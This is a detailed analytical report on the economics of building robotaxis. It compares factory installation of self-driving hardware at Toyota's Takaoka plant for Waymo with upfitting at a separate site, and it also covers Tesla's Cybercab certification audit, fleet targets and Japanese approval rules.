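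The factory can build far more Cybercabs than Tesla has put on the road. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports an installed capacity of more than 125,000 a year, or 500 per working day. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by 26 November (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*), which is a little over two days' output at full capacity. Actual production is certainly much lower. In the third quarter Tesla built about 7,000 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, and that figure includes the Cybertruck pickup as well as any Cybercabs.

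Not all the registered Cybercabs were in service. Riders who log the Cybercabs they see had recorded 518 of the 1,107, though they will have missed some cars in service. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) notes that registration doesn't mean a car has begun to carry passengers, and that in mid-November the public could still ride in a Cybercab only in Austin. The number of registered Cybercabs had stood at 573 from late October until Tesla added 200 in a single day. Such jumps reflect when Tesla files its paperwork, so they are a poor guide to how fast it builds cars. A video from Dallas, where Tesla was preparing to launch, showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a car park.

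Tesla's legal position is also unsettled. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards instead of seeking type approval, and the regulator can check afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose vehicle also lacks manual controls, asked the regulator for approval and obtained it in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

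The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab certification on 3 September 2026, the day the car entered service. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It is partly about how far Tesla relied on the argument that some federal safety standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that twelve days later the agency ordered Tesla to justify its certification under oath, with up to $139 million at stake. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions by early November, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

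Tesla is expanding production anyway. *Tesla to wind down Cybertruck production at Texas factory next year* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company will end Cybertruck production in Texas by mid-2027 to make room for the Cybercab. Tesla also plans to spend 3 billion euros on its plant near Berlin, where a new building could eventually produce up to 1 million Cybercabs a year, starting in 2029. *Tesla Bets $3.3 Billion On Cybercab Production At Giga Berlin* (Potter) notes that this is Tesla's own long-term target. If the regulator rejected Tesla's certification, the company would have a lot of capacity for a car it couldn't use in its largest market. The Takaoka bZ4X should avoid this problem if it keeps the standard car's steering wheel and pedals.

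### Why the cost figures don't compare

The companies' figures measure different things. Pony.ai's 70% is a change in the price of parts for the kit. Ammann's "half" was a forecast for a complete vehicle at a volume that GM never reached. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2024 that the Cybercab would cost less than $30,000, but that is the price to a buyer, which could be above or below the cost of making the car. GM's $10 billion covers years of software development as well as cars.

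None of these figures isolates the labour and transport saved by installing the kit where the car is built, which is the change at Takaoka. To measure that saving, a company would have to fit the same kit to the same model both in the carmaker's plant and at a separate site, then publish both costs. Waymo may soon be able to roughly compare Mesa with Takaoka, but it would have little reason to share the result.

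### Production and permission

| Project | Where the hardware goes in | Announced plan | Output or stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai and GAC Toyota, bZ4X | GAC Toyota's plant in Guangzhou | More than 1,000 in 2026 | Public service from November 2026; number built not published |
| GM and Cruise, Bolt and Origin | GM's plants in Michigan | Up to 2,500 Origins a year | 950 cars in the 2023 recall; hundreds of Origins; ended in 2024 |
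| Lucid, Nuro and Uber, Gravity | Lucid's assembly line in Arizona | At least 20,000 over six years | Road tests from December 2025 |
| Volkswagen and Mobileye, ID. Buzz AD | Volkswagen's plant in Hannover | Thousands for Uber over a decade | Production version shown in June 2025 |
| Tesla, Cybercab | Tesla's plant in Texas | Capacity above 125,000 a year | 1,107 registered in Texas by 26 November 2026 |

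Factory installation has produced robotaxis in the hundreds and low thousands, and so has upfitting. The two methods can be compared directly in Texas, where Tesla had 1,507 driverless cars on the state's register on 17 November, all finished in its own factories, and Waymo had 1,321, all upfitted. Tesla's lead of 186 was smaller than the batch of Cybercabs it had registered that day, and the two companies had already swapped places twice that month. Registrations are a crude measure of a working fleet, but there is no sign in these figures that upfitting has held Waymo back so far.

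GM had cars and plants when California suspended its permits, so permission limited it more than production did. Permission has also mattered for Pony.ai. A licence it obtained in April 2026 let it expand into more of central Guangzhou, which gave any extra cars more places to operate. Its two service areas there have since joined into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres.

A lack of permission explains Tesla's case less well. Its Cybercabs could legally carry passengers in Texas while the federal audit continued, and it had hundreds more of them than riders had seen. Either the company was still preparing its system for new areas or it was waiting for depots, chargers and staff. Volkswagen's delay also began with the driving system, and permission became an issue only later. Most of these projects lacked a system that both the company and the authorities trusted in a particular place,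 which is a broader problem than a lack of permission.

Waymo is further along than the others in that respect, at least in the United States, and may be the first company limited mainly by production. A plant that can add thousands of cars without a second factory would then be more useful to Waymo than it was to Cruise. In Japan, though, Waymo has not yet opened a service to the public, and the first cars from Takaoka will probably spend months in testing however quickly Toyota can build them.

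## How much money could factory installation save?

Neither Toyota nor Waymo has promised that installing the hardware at Takaoka will save money. Toyota says in its release that the partnership will "accelerate scaling" of Level 4 cars, but neither that release nor the version Waymo posted includes a cost figure.

The best-known claim of a saving is the quotation that TecStudio wrongly attributes to the announcement. TecStudio's article adds that Waymo expects lower costs, but the quotation's wording suggests that it is analysis by The Verge, its source. According to the quotation, the method "can" remove some costs and would "possibly" make the cars cheaper for Waymo, and companies rarely say "possibly" about a benefit they are announcing.

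Waymo has claimed savings from other changes. When it presented the sixth-generation kit in 2024, it said the new sensors cost much less than the old ones. In January 2026 its spokesman Chris Bonelli told InsideEVs that using fewer sensors made the Ojai cheaper to scale and simpler to manufacture, according to Molla's *What Waymo’s new van means for Tesla*. Both claims concern the kit, which would cost the same wherever workers installed it. Waymo also said in 2025 that new procedures had made commissioning at its Mesa plant much quicker and cheaper, so upfitting may already have achieved some of the savings expected from Takaoka.

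### What each part of a robotaxi costs

The cost of a robotaxi has five parts: the base vehicle, the hardware kit, installation labour, transport and commissioning. Waymo has not published a full breakdown for any of its cars, and outside estimates differ by far more than factory installation could save.

The base vehicle for Waymo's Ojai is usually put at $38,000. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build* reports this as the cost of the car from Zeekr. But four months earlier, Molla explained that a similar Zeekr retails for about that much, so the figure may be a retail price rather than what Waymo pays. The two can differ a lot. Articles commonly put the Jaguar I-PACE at $75,000, while longform.social, a weak source, claims Waymo paid about $50,000 each because it bought thousands. Toyota hasn't disclosed what it will charge for a robotaxi bZ4X.

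The kit is harder to price. New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware* (2026) attributes to Waymo a figure of under $20,000 per car, less than half the cost of the earlier setup. Electrek's *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver, targets 1M weekly rides* gave the same figure as an expectation in February, and Electrek called it a "target" in May. But Morgan Stanley had estimated about $85,000 for the sixth-generation equipment, according to Molla. Adding a $38,000 car gives roughly the $125,000 that many articles quote for a complete Ojai.

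The Next Web reports a total of $125,000, with $38,000 for the car and $20,000 for the kit, which leaves at least $67,000 unexplained. Installation and shipping can't plausibly cost that much. More likely, the $20,000 figure and Morgan Stanley's estimate of $120,000 to $130,000 for the fifth-generation equipment measure different things. A fall from that estimate to under $20,000 would be a cut of more than 80%, but the new kit is described as costing "less than half" as much as its predecessor. That phrase better fits a predecessor that cost around $40,000. The lower figure may therefore cover only some of the parts, or it may be a price Waymo hopes to pay at high volume. Morgan Stanley's estimate is also older and may be out of date.

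A third estimate separates out the work that factory installation would change. In March, Gary Black Tracker (2026), a social media account that follows the investor Gary Black, put the cost of a delivered Ojai at about $75,000: $40,000 for the car, $10,000 for sensors, $14,000 for computers and $10,000 for integration and shipping. (The parts add up to $74,000.) The post doesn't explain where these numbers came from, so the $10,000 for integration and shipping is at best an informed guess.

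| Part | Best recent figure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | About $38,000 for an Ojai | January and May 2026 | Reported; possibly a retail price |
| Hardware kit | Under $20,000 | February to May 2026 | Reported as an expectation or target |
| Hardware kit, other estimates | $24,000 or about $85,000 | March and January 2026 | Estimated |
| Installation labour and transport | $10,000 together | March 2026 | Estimated |
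| Commissioning | None; possibly within the $10,000 | | Not disclosed |

Estimates of the total vary just as much. Live in the Future, a technology site, found figures for the Ojai from $50,000 to $75,000, all well below Morgan Stanley's. It isn't always clear whether an estimate includes import duties.

### The $50,000 Ioniq 5

The value reported for the Hyundai order assumes about $50,000 a car. AutoTechInsight calls the cars "autonomous vehicles" but doesn't specify whether that price includes Waymo's kit. The price almost certainly excludes the kit, because Hyundai neither makes nor installs it. Waymo would pay extra for the hardware and its installation in Mesa.

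Rallies' *Waymo’s Ojai Robotaxi Slashes Sensors 42% and Costs $75K Versus $150K+ Jaguars* weakly supports this. The investment site's summary puts an "AV-ready" Ioniq 5 at over $50,000 and the cheapest retail version at about $35,000. It also gives the Ojai's total cost as the cost of its hardware, so it isn't a careful source. If its prices are right, the AV-ready car costs about $15,000 more than the cheapest retail version. Some of the difference could come from a better trim level, and some would pay for the backup steering, backup brakes and power doors.

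The bZ4X will need most of the same equipment. Toyota has to pay for a second braking system whether workers install the lidars in Takaoka or in Arizona, so factory installation doesn't reduce this cost.

### How much of the bill Takaoka could remove

Factory installation mainly affects the cost of labour, transport and commissioning. Cheaper sensors and chips would reduce the cost of the kit wherever it is installed, as they did for Pony.ai. The $10,000 estimate for integration and shipping is therefore a rough upper limit on the saving. The actual saving should be well below that, because someone still has to install the kit and deliver the car.

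A bottom-up estimate gives a similar result. At the Mesa plant's 2025 pace, a car may have taken about 48 hours of labour, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed $50 an hour, including benefits. If Takaoka needed a quarter of the time, the labour would cost $600, a saving of $1,800. Avoiding a truck or ship to the second plant might save another $1,000. If a $50,000 car no longer had to wait three months for its kit, that would save a further $1,000 in interest at 8%. These savings total $3,800 per car. Closing or never opening a second building would also save rent and managers' salaries, so $5,000 is a reasonable, if slightly generous, round number for an example.

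Factory installation would probably save little on commissioning. Each car would still need its sensors measured and its software loaded, and these jobs take about as long wherever they are done. Cars already leave Mesa almost ready for passengers, so any saving would come from workers finding faults earlier, before other parts cover them.

For robotaxis that will operate in Japan, the transport saving depends on where Waymo would otherwise install the kits. If it would send the bZ4Xs to Arizona and back, factory installation would avoid two Pacific crossings. But Waymo could also rent a workshop near Tokyo. Cars bound for Tokyo have to travel there from Toyota City anyway, so stopping at a workshop would add almost nothing to the journey. Compared with that option, installation at Takaoka would save labour and duplicated management, but hardly any transport.

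It is also unclear how Toyota and Waymo would split the savings. If the work costs $5,000 less and Toyota lowers its price by $2,000, Toyota keeps the other $3,000 for tooling and profit. The calculations below treat the two companies as one, so they show the most that Waymo could gain.

### From dollars per car to cents per mile

A robotaxi earns its money by the mile, so the useful measure is how much of the car's cost each mile has to cover:

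capital cost per mile = (total vehicle cost − resale value) ÷ (miles per year × years in service)

If factory installation saves $5,000 on a car that runs 50,000 miles a year for five years, the saving is 2 cents a mile over the car's 250,000 miles.

The assumed mileage is realistic for Waymo. Electrek reported in February that the company had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, and by the end of June the total was over 270 million. That is about 70 million miles in four and a half months, or about 185 million a year. With 2,500 to 3,500 cars, each would average roughly 53,000 to 74,000 miles a year. Five years is more of a guess, since Waymo's oldest cars have been driven this much only recently.

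Different assumptions change the result, but not its order of magnitude. If a car runs 30,000 miles a year for four years, or 120,000 miles in total, the saving rises to about 4 cents a mile. At 70,000 miles a year for six years, it falls to just over 1 cent. Resale value also matters if the installation method affects it. Cables laid before the trim goes in are hard to remove, and if this lowered the used car's price by $1,000, the saving in this section's first example would fall to 1.6 cents a mile.

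By the same formula, the saving is small compared with the uncertainty in the cars' cost. This table assumes 250,000 miles and no resale value.

| Estimate for the complete car | Total cost | Capital cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| I-PACE, quoted by The Next Web | $200,000 | 80 cents |
| Ojai, Morgan Stanley | $125,000 | 50 cents |
| Ojai, Gary Black Tracker | $75,000 | 30 cents |
| Ojai, lowest estimate in Live in the Future | $50,000 | 20 cents |

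If the first two rows are right, Waymo saved 30 cents a mile by replacing the I-PACE with the Ojai, which it also upfits. That is fifteen times as much as factory installation would save in the example.

### Fares and running costs

Electrek puts Waymo's price at $5.72 per kilometre, or about $9.20 per mile, and Tesla's at $1.99 per kilometre. It calls these figures costs, but they appear to be what riders pay. A saving of 2 cents per mile would be about 0.2% of Waymo's price. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a robotaxi also drives without passengers, and an average price per kilometre can give too much weight to short, expensive rides.

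Revenue per mile driven is a better yardstick. The Next Web cites an estimate of $350 million for Waymo's annual revenue. Electrek reported a fleet of 2,500 cars in February, so each car brings in about $140,000 a year, or $2.80 per mile if it drives 50,000 miles a year. The saving of 2 cents per mile is 0.7% of that.

Waymo doesn't publish what it spends on cleaning, charging, depots or remote assistance (staff who help a car from a distance when it can't resolve a situation). The table below uses assumed prices to show the likely scale of these costs. A car that drives 50,000 miles a year covers about 137 miles a day.

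| Item | Assumption | Cents per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.41 kWh a mile at 20 cents per kWh | 8 |
| Cleaning | One $15 cleaning a day | 11 |
| Remote assistance | One person at $40 an hour for every 20 cars, 16 hours a day | 23 |
| Depot | $300 a month for each car's space and charger | 7 |
| Saving from factory installation | $5,000 over 250,000 miles | 2 |

The electricity figure is based on the standard bZ4X's American range and the illustrative 1-kilowatt kit. The other rows are rougher estimates, and the table leaves out repairs, insurance and local staff. Even so, the four running costs come to about 50 cents a mile, and fairly small changes in them would matter as much as the whole saving at Takaoka. For example, if each remote assistant looked after 22 cars instead of 20, the cost would fall by about 2 cents a mile.

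The choice of car also affects these costs. Electrek reports that, according to Waymo, the Ojai has an easier-to-clean interior, faster charging and a modular design that simplifies repairs. If the bZ4X, which began as a family car, took five minutes longer to clean each day than an Ojai, the extra labour would cost 1.8 cents a mile at $30 an hour and use up nearly all of the $5,000. Neither company has said how the two cars' cleaning times compare.

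### How many cars would pay for the line

Factory installation needs money in advance, for fixtures, calibration bays, test equipment, training and engineering. The two companies recover it only if they build enough cars:

cars needed = extra fixed cost of the line ÷ saving per car

If the line costs $50 million more to set up than upfitting would, and each car costs $5,000 less, factory installation breaks even at 10,000 cars. Below that number, upfitting is cheaper. With 1,000 cars, for example, the companies would save $5 million after spending an extra $50 million on setup.

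Toyota hasn't disclosed what the work at Takaoka will cost. A few bays in a corner of the plant could cost much less than $50 million, while GM planned to spend $100 million on two plants for its self-driving Bolt. The higher the cost, the more cars it would take to recover it.

| Extra fixed cost | $2,000 saved per car | $5,000 saved per car | $10,000 saved per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5,000 cars | 2,000 cars | 1,000 cars |
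| $50 million | 25,000 cars | 10,000 cars | 5,000 cars |
| $100 million | 50,000 cars | 20,000 cars | 10,000 cars |

This is another reason to expect Toyota to use a separate area at first. That would save less on labour than installing on the main line, but it could pay for itself after a few thousand cars, and Toyota could move work to the main line later if orders grew.

The formula includes only the extra fixed cost of factory installation, because upfitting has fixed costs too. If Waymo would otherwise have to spend $20 million on a workshop in Japan, only $30 million of the $50 million is extra, and the break-even point drops to 6,000 cars. But if the Mesa plant has room to spare, upfitting the Toyotas there would cost little beyond labour and shipping, because the building and equipment are already paid for.

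The break-even point is harder to reach when production is spread over several years. Producing 10,000 cars evenly over five years means making 2,000 a year, or eight per working day. If the companies also had to earn 8% a year on their investment, they would need about 12,500 cars. At 1,000 cars a year, Pony.ai's target for its own bZ4X, even 10,000 would take a decade, and Waymo would probably have replaced its hardware at least once by then.

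Each change of kit would raise the break-even point. If a change costs $10 million at a carmaker's plant and $2 million at Mesa, the $8 million difference adds 1,600 cars to that point. A company that expects to redesign its sensors every two years should therefore be much more reluctant to use a carmaker's line than one that expects to keep them for six.

Robotaxis could also delay production of the ordinary cars on the line. Suppose the line produces a car every 2.4 minutes, as the press estimate of its capacity implies, and Toyota makes a $3,000 profit on each. If a robotaxi held up the line for four minutes and Toyota couldn't make up the lost production later, it would lose about 1.7 cars, or $5,000 in profit, which would cancel the saving on that robotaxi.

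Upfitting is cheaper for small orders, for hardware that changes often, and for a company that can send several models through one plant it already has. Waymo met all of these conditions in 2025. Factory installation suits a large, steady order for one model with hardware that rarely changes, which Waymo may have by 2030 but doesn't have yet.

### Is the car what makes robotaxis lose money?

Savings from factory installation may matter little if the price of the car isn't what keeps robotaxis unprofitable. The accounts of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, give some support to that objection. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's costs separately, but Other Bets, the unit that includes Waymo, lost $3.6 billion on revenue of $370 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *Waymo's next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers* (Hawkins, 2026).

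The cars can account for very little of this loss. Waymo had about 2,500 of them. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost $500 million, or $25 million a quarter spread over five years. That is 0.7% of the unit's loss. Other Bets includes other companies, but if Waymo were responsible for only 25% of the loss, the cars would still be less than 3% of Waymo's share. Most of the money must have gone elsewhere, presumably to engineers, computing, new cities and day-to-day operations.

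The retrofitted Jaguar accounts for only a small part of what a Waymo ride reportedly costs. Electrek's February figures of 400,000 paid rides a week on 2,500 cars work out to 160 rides per car per week, or about 41,600 over five years. At that rate, a $200,000 car costs less than $5 per ride, and a $5,000 saving is worth 12 cents per ride. Longform.social reports independent estimates that a $20 ride costs Waymo $50 to $100, and attributes much of the gap to the car. The car would have to wear out within months to explain a gap of $30 to $80.

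Tesla's experience also suggests that a cheap car isn't enough. Morgan Stanley put the Tesla robotaxis then in service at about $36,000 each, according to Molla, less than a third of its estimate for an Ojai. Yet Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla across the United States in October 2026. Electrek argued in February that safety, not cost, was holding Tesla back. Tesla also started its service much later, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cheaper cars.

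Others think the car's price matters a great deal. The Next Web calls it the fundamental business problem, because robotaxis have always been too expensive to scale profitably. Hawkins argues more cautiously that lower costs will become more important as the companies expand. Waymo has to buy each extra car but doesn't have to develop its software again. A fleet of 100,000 Ojais at $125,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year over five years, compared with $100 million a year for the I-PACE fleet in the example above. For a fleet of 100,000, saving $5,000 per car would be worth $100 million a year.

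Lower vehicle costs also let a company buy more cars with the money it has raised. Waymo raised $16 billion in its February 2026 funding round. That would buy 128,000 cars at $125,000 each, or about 133,000 at $120,000, an increase of about 4%. Waymo won't spend the whole sum on cars, but the percentage increase is the same for any part of it.

The reply is strongest if fares fall. At $2.80 a mile driven, a car brings in $140,000 a year. Running costs, at the assumed 50 cents a mile, take $25,000, and a $125,000 car takes another $25,000 a year, which would leave $90,000 for engineering and other overheads. If competition pushed revenue down to 80 cents a mile, or $40,000 a year, the same car would lose $10,000 a year before overheads, while a $75,000 car would break even. Cutting another $5,000 from the cheaper car's cost would produce a profit of $1,000 a year. So vehicle cost matters little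 to Waymo's losses today, but it could determine whether the company can afford to run robotaxis at or below the price of an ordinary taxi.

Factory installation could be worth more for getting robotaxis into service sooner than for making them cheaper to build. A robotaxi that brings in $140,000 a year takes about thirteen days to bring in $5,000, the assumed saving on its construction, so starting service two weeks earlier would be worth about as much in revenue. Some of that revenue would go toward running the car, and earlier delivery helps only if riders, chargers and a permit are ready when the car arrives.

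## How many robotaxis could the plan add, and where could they run?

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. A few per cent of the cars that Takaoka can build would be a large addition to a fleet of that size. But the first bZ4Xs will only begin testing in 2027, in a country where Waymo has no public service yet, so Takaoka can contribute little to the 2027 target and matters more for later years.

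### Waymo's fleet and its targets

*Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story on DiMauro's article, gives an intermediate goal of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. The 8,000 and 20,000 goals both come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the existing fleet slightly higher, at 4,000 to 4,500 cars.

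Going from 4,000 to 8,000 cars between mid-October and New Year would mean adding about 380 a week, or 76 per working day, which is about five times the rate at which Waymo was importing Ojais earlier in the year. The goal looks more plausible if it counts all the cars Waymo owns. Waymo had planned for about 3,500 Jaguar I-PACEs and had imported more than 3,200 Ojais by August. If imports continued at about 325 a month, it would have about 4,500 Ojais by the end of December, and 8,000 cars altogether. That total includes cars waiting for hardware kits, cars in repair and test cars, so fewer would be carrying passengers.

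The 2027 goal is harder because it requires another 12,000 cars in a year, or 48 per working day, about three times the 2026 import rate. Waymo would need both the Ioniq 5 and a much faster plant in Mesa.

Waymo seems able to afford the cars. At $125,000 each, a high estimate for a finished Ojai, 16,000 more would cost $2 billion, and Waymo closed a $5 billion loan in October. But it has other uses for the cash. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, and that Waymo now operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as "up next".

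Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces estimates that Bloomberg made around the start of September. The last column is the number of cars divided by the service area. Many of the figures are minimums, so the results are approximate.

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (km²) | Cars per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over 1,200 | Over 860 | 1.4 |
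| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 310 | 2.9 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | Over 900 | 0.6 |
| Austin | Over 300 | Over 390 | 0.8 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 260 | 0.8 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | 155 | 0.6 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 150 | 0.3 |

Including Atlanta, Dallas and Houston, which are not in the table, the minimums add up to 3,600 cars, which is consistent with a total of about 4,000. More than half of the cars were in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while several cities where service began in 2026 had 100 or fewer. So a new city needs few cars at first, which is a reason not to expect thousands of bZ4Xs in Japan in the first year.

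### Half a million rides a week, or more

Waymo's official figure for paid rides has barely changed since March 2026, when it announced 500,000 a week. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls, and that a Waymo spokesperson still said "over half a million" on 17 November. On 3 December, 中财网's *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, also gave more than 500,000.

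The true number of weekly rides is probably higher. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses Waymo's mandatory reports to the state to calculate that it completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. If it had 2,100 cars there, based on Bloomberg's estimates for San Francisco and Los Angeles, each gave about 170 rides a week. At that rate, a fleet of 4,000 would give 680,000. The newer cities are probably quieter, so 600,000 may be closer, but this calculation relies on two sets of rough figures.

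Either number is well short of Waymo's own target. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana promising one million trips a week by the end of 2026. In February, she was still describing how Waymo would get there, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Reaching the target would take almost 6,000 cars in service at 170 rides per car a week.

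More cars don't always produce more rides. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California but gave 3% fewer rides. The share of miles with no rider on board rose from 41% to almost 48%. Hubbard's possible explanations include a fleet that grew faster than demand, driving in areas Waymo planned to open, and a long pause in freeway driving that left cars badly distributed. The data don't show how much each contributed. If weak demand is the main reason, extra cars from any factory would mostly add empty miles until fares fell or new areas opened.

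### A small share of the bZ4X line

The closest figure to bZ4X production is a press estimate that Takaoka's electric line can build 100,000 cars a year. The plant's bZ4X output is probably lower because the C-HR+ apparently uses some of that capacity, but Toyota also builds the bZ4X at Motomachi. Toyota sold about 18,500 bZ4Xs in the United States in 2024, before the facelift and before Takaoka began building the car.

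The table shows what different shares would add if the line built 100,000 cars a year, or half that number.

| Share built as robotaxis | From 100,000 cars a year | From 50,000 cars a year | First figure compared with a fleet of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 25% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 125% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 250% |

One per cent of the line's capacity is four cars per working day. Over a year, that would equal a quarter of the fleet that Waymo took more than a decade to build, which is the main reason a carmaker's plant attracts so much attention. Waymo's reported goal for 2027 would take up only about an eighth of the line's capacity.

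Robotaxis also wear out, so some of each year's production has to replace old cars. In the long run,

fleet size = robotaxis built per year × years in service

If each car lasts five years, building 1,000 cars a year can sustain a fleet of at most 5,000. A fleet of 20,000 would need 4,000 new cars a year to stay the same size, or 4% of the line's estimated capacity. If each car lasted only four years, that fleet would need 5,000 new cars a year.

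None of this is a forecast. Toyota hasn't said it will build robotaxis at any of these rates, and a carmaker can have spare capacity for years without a customer for it.

### Four limits on the number of cars in service

Four things have to be available before a robotaxi can carry riders, and the scarcest of them sets the pace:

robotaxis added = the smallest of (base vehicles, hardware kits, cars commissioned, cars that permits and depots allow)

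To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose that in one year Toyota can build 2,000 base vehicles for Waymo, suppliers can deliver 1,500 kits, technicians can commission 1,200 cars, and the company has permits and depot space for 300.

| Limit | Starting case | Twice as many base vehicles | More permits and depots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicles | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Hardware kits | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
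| Cars commissioned | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Permits and depots | 300 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Robotaxis added | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |

Doubling the number of base vehicles would not add any robotaxis, because Waymo already has more base vehicles than it can use. Larger permits and depots would add 900 robotaxis before commissioning became the limit.

Takaoka will clearly help with the supply of base vehicles, and it should also help with commissioning if workers there find faults earlier than they would at a separate site. It won't increase the supply of kits, though. Takaoka and Mesa would presumably use the same suppliers, so if lidars were scarce, each kit sent to Takaoka would mean one fewer Ojai or Ioniq 5. To add 12,000 cars in 2027, Waymo needs about 156,000 cameras, 48,000 lidars and 72,000 radars, assuming the sixth-generation kit. That many lidars is a large order for a single customer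 with its own design, though the camera order is small for the electronics industry.

If kits run short, Takaoka has an advantage over Mesa because Toyota can build ordinary bZ4Xs until the kits arrive, whereas Waymo has to pay to keep unfinished Ojais in a car park.

Regulators can narrow permits as well as expand them. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into construction zones. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. The company said the pause was temporary, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

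It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months until the end of July, and Hubbard calculates that rides in California averaged 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June. Rides rose by about 24% in September as freeway access returned. The timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the dip, but it suggests that an existing fleet's usefulness can depend heavily on where the cars may drive, and changes at a factory can't make up for restrictions on that.

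Depots would take longer to set up. A bZ4X that drives 137 miles (220 km) a day would use about 56 kWh, at the consumption assumed for the running costs above, so 500 of them would need about 28 MWh a day. Charging them all in eight hours overnight would take a steady 3.5 MW, which is a large new connection for an electricity company to provide in central Tokyo or London. The cars would also need parking spaces, and land is expensive in both cities.

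Stumpf points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that expansion requires more people to help the cars remotely, as well as more vans and sensors. In California, Waymo's remote team dealt with about 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. At that rate, 500 cars would need help about 340 times a day, and they might need it more often in a new country. Hubbard found that the rate per mile stayed the same when more cars drove empty, so cars without passengers also need remote help.

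### Tokyo

Waymo has been preparing for Tokyo since before the Toyota deal took shape. In April 2025, Nihon Kotsu's drivers began driving Waymo's Jaguar I-PACEs in seven central wards (Chiyoda, Chuo, Koto, Minato, Shibuya, Shinagawa and Shinjuku) to map streets and record how people drive, walk and cycle. In the service planned for 2027, Waymo's partners would keep the roles they already have in the city's taxi trade, with GO's app bringing in customers and Nihon Kotsu contributing its experience of running a large fleet.

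The seven wards cover about 140 square kilometres. Waymo would need about 50 cars to match its density in Orlando, and about 400 to match its density in Los Angeles. Tokyo is far more densely populated than either city, but it also has excellent trains and many ordinary taxis, so it is hard to guess where in that range demand would fall. Using 1% of the line's capacity, Takaoka could build 50 robotaxis in two and a half weeks and 400 in 20 weeks. The supply of base vehicles is therefore unlikely to limit a first service in central Tokyo, whether or not that service uses the bZ4X.

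News On Japan reports that the companies still have to settle the bZ4X's operating conditions and service areas. Japanese approvals depend on both, so the companies can't finish the paperwork until they have chosen where to operate.

### Three permissions for a Japanese robotaxi

A Level 4 taxi in Japan needs approval as a vehicle, permission to drive without a driver, and a licence to carry paying passengers. Different authorities deal with each.

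The transport ministry approves the vehicle under the Road Transport Vehicle Act. Since 2020, that law has treated an automated driving system as a regulated part of the car, like the brakes or lights. The ministry also sets the conditions under which the system may work, which can include the roads, speed and weather. If those conditions are no longer met, for instance because of heavy snow, the system must be able to stop the car safely.

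Waymo will need permission from the public safety commission, which oversees the local police, in each prefecture where it runs cars without a person in charge. A revision of the Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023 created a category for this kind of driving, called specified automated operation. The operator submits a plan that sets out where and when the cars will run and how its staff will respond to a breakdown or crash. It also has to appoint a supervisor, who may monitor the cars remotely. Before deciding, the commission consults the transport ministry and the local mayors. A permission for Tokyo doesn't cover Toyota City, which is in Aichi Prefecture.

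The Road Transport Act requires a licence to carry passengers for money. Even if Toyota got full approval for the car, that would not give Toyota or Waymo the right to run a taxi service. Nihon Kotsu already has a taxi licence, which is one practical reason for Waymo to work with it.

### Factory-built cars and type approval in Japan

Under Japan's usual form of type approval, a carmaker submits a design with sample cars and shows the ministry that it can build every later car to the same standard. The carmaker then inspects each finished car itself and issues a certificate, which the owner can use to register the car without taking it to a government inspection site. A car without a valid certificate has to go through an individual examination.

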